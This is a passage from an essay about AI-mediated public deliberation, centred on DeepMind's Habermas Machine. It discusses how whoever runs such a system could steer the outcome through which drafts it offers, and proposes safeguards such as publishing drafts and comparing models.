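AI can also mediate the discussion. In 2024 Google DeepMind published tests of a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several statements of common ground, predicted how each person would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Participants then criticised that statement, and the system revised it. They preferred the system's statements to those of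 human mediators 56% of the time.

This could let far more people deliberate than a human moderator could handle, but whoever runs the system can influence the result without arguing for anything. Suppose a third of the members want to delay the data centre until the state finishes studying its water use. If no draft mentions a delay, members can only choose the best of the drafts they are given, and the final statement may win sincere support from nearly everyone. The method of choosing drafts also resembles the one that made chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments, since in both a model predicts which text people will accept.

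A city could reduce this risk by publishing every draft along with the members' original opinions, and by letting members write and vote on their own statements. It could also run the same opinions through models from two companies and have the members discuss any important differences between the results. But all the large AI companies need data centres, so a human moderator from outside the industry may be better for questions about them.
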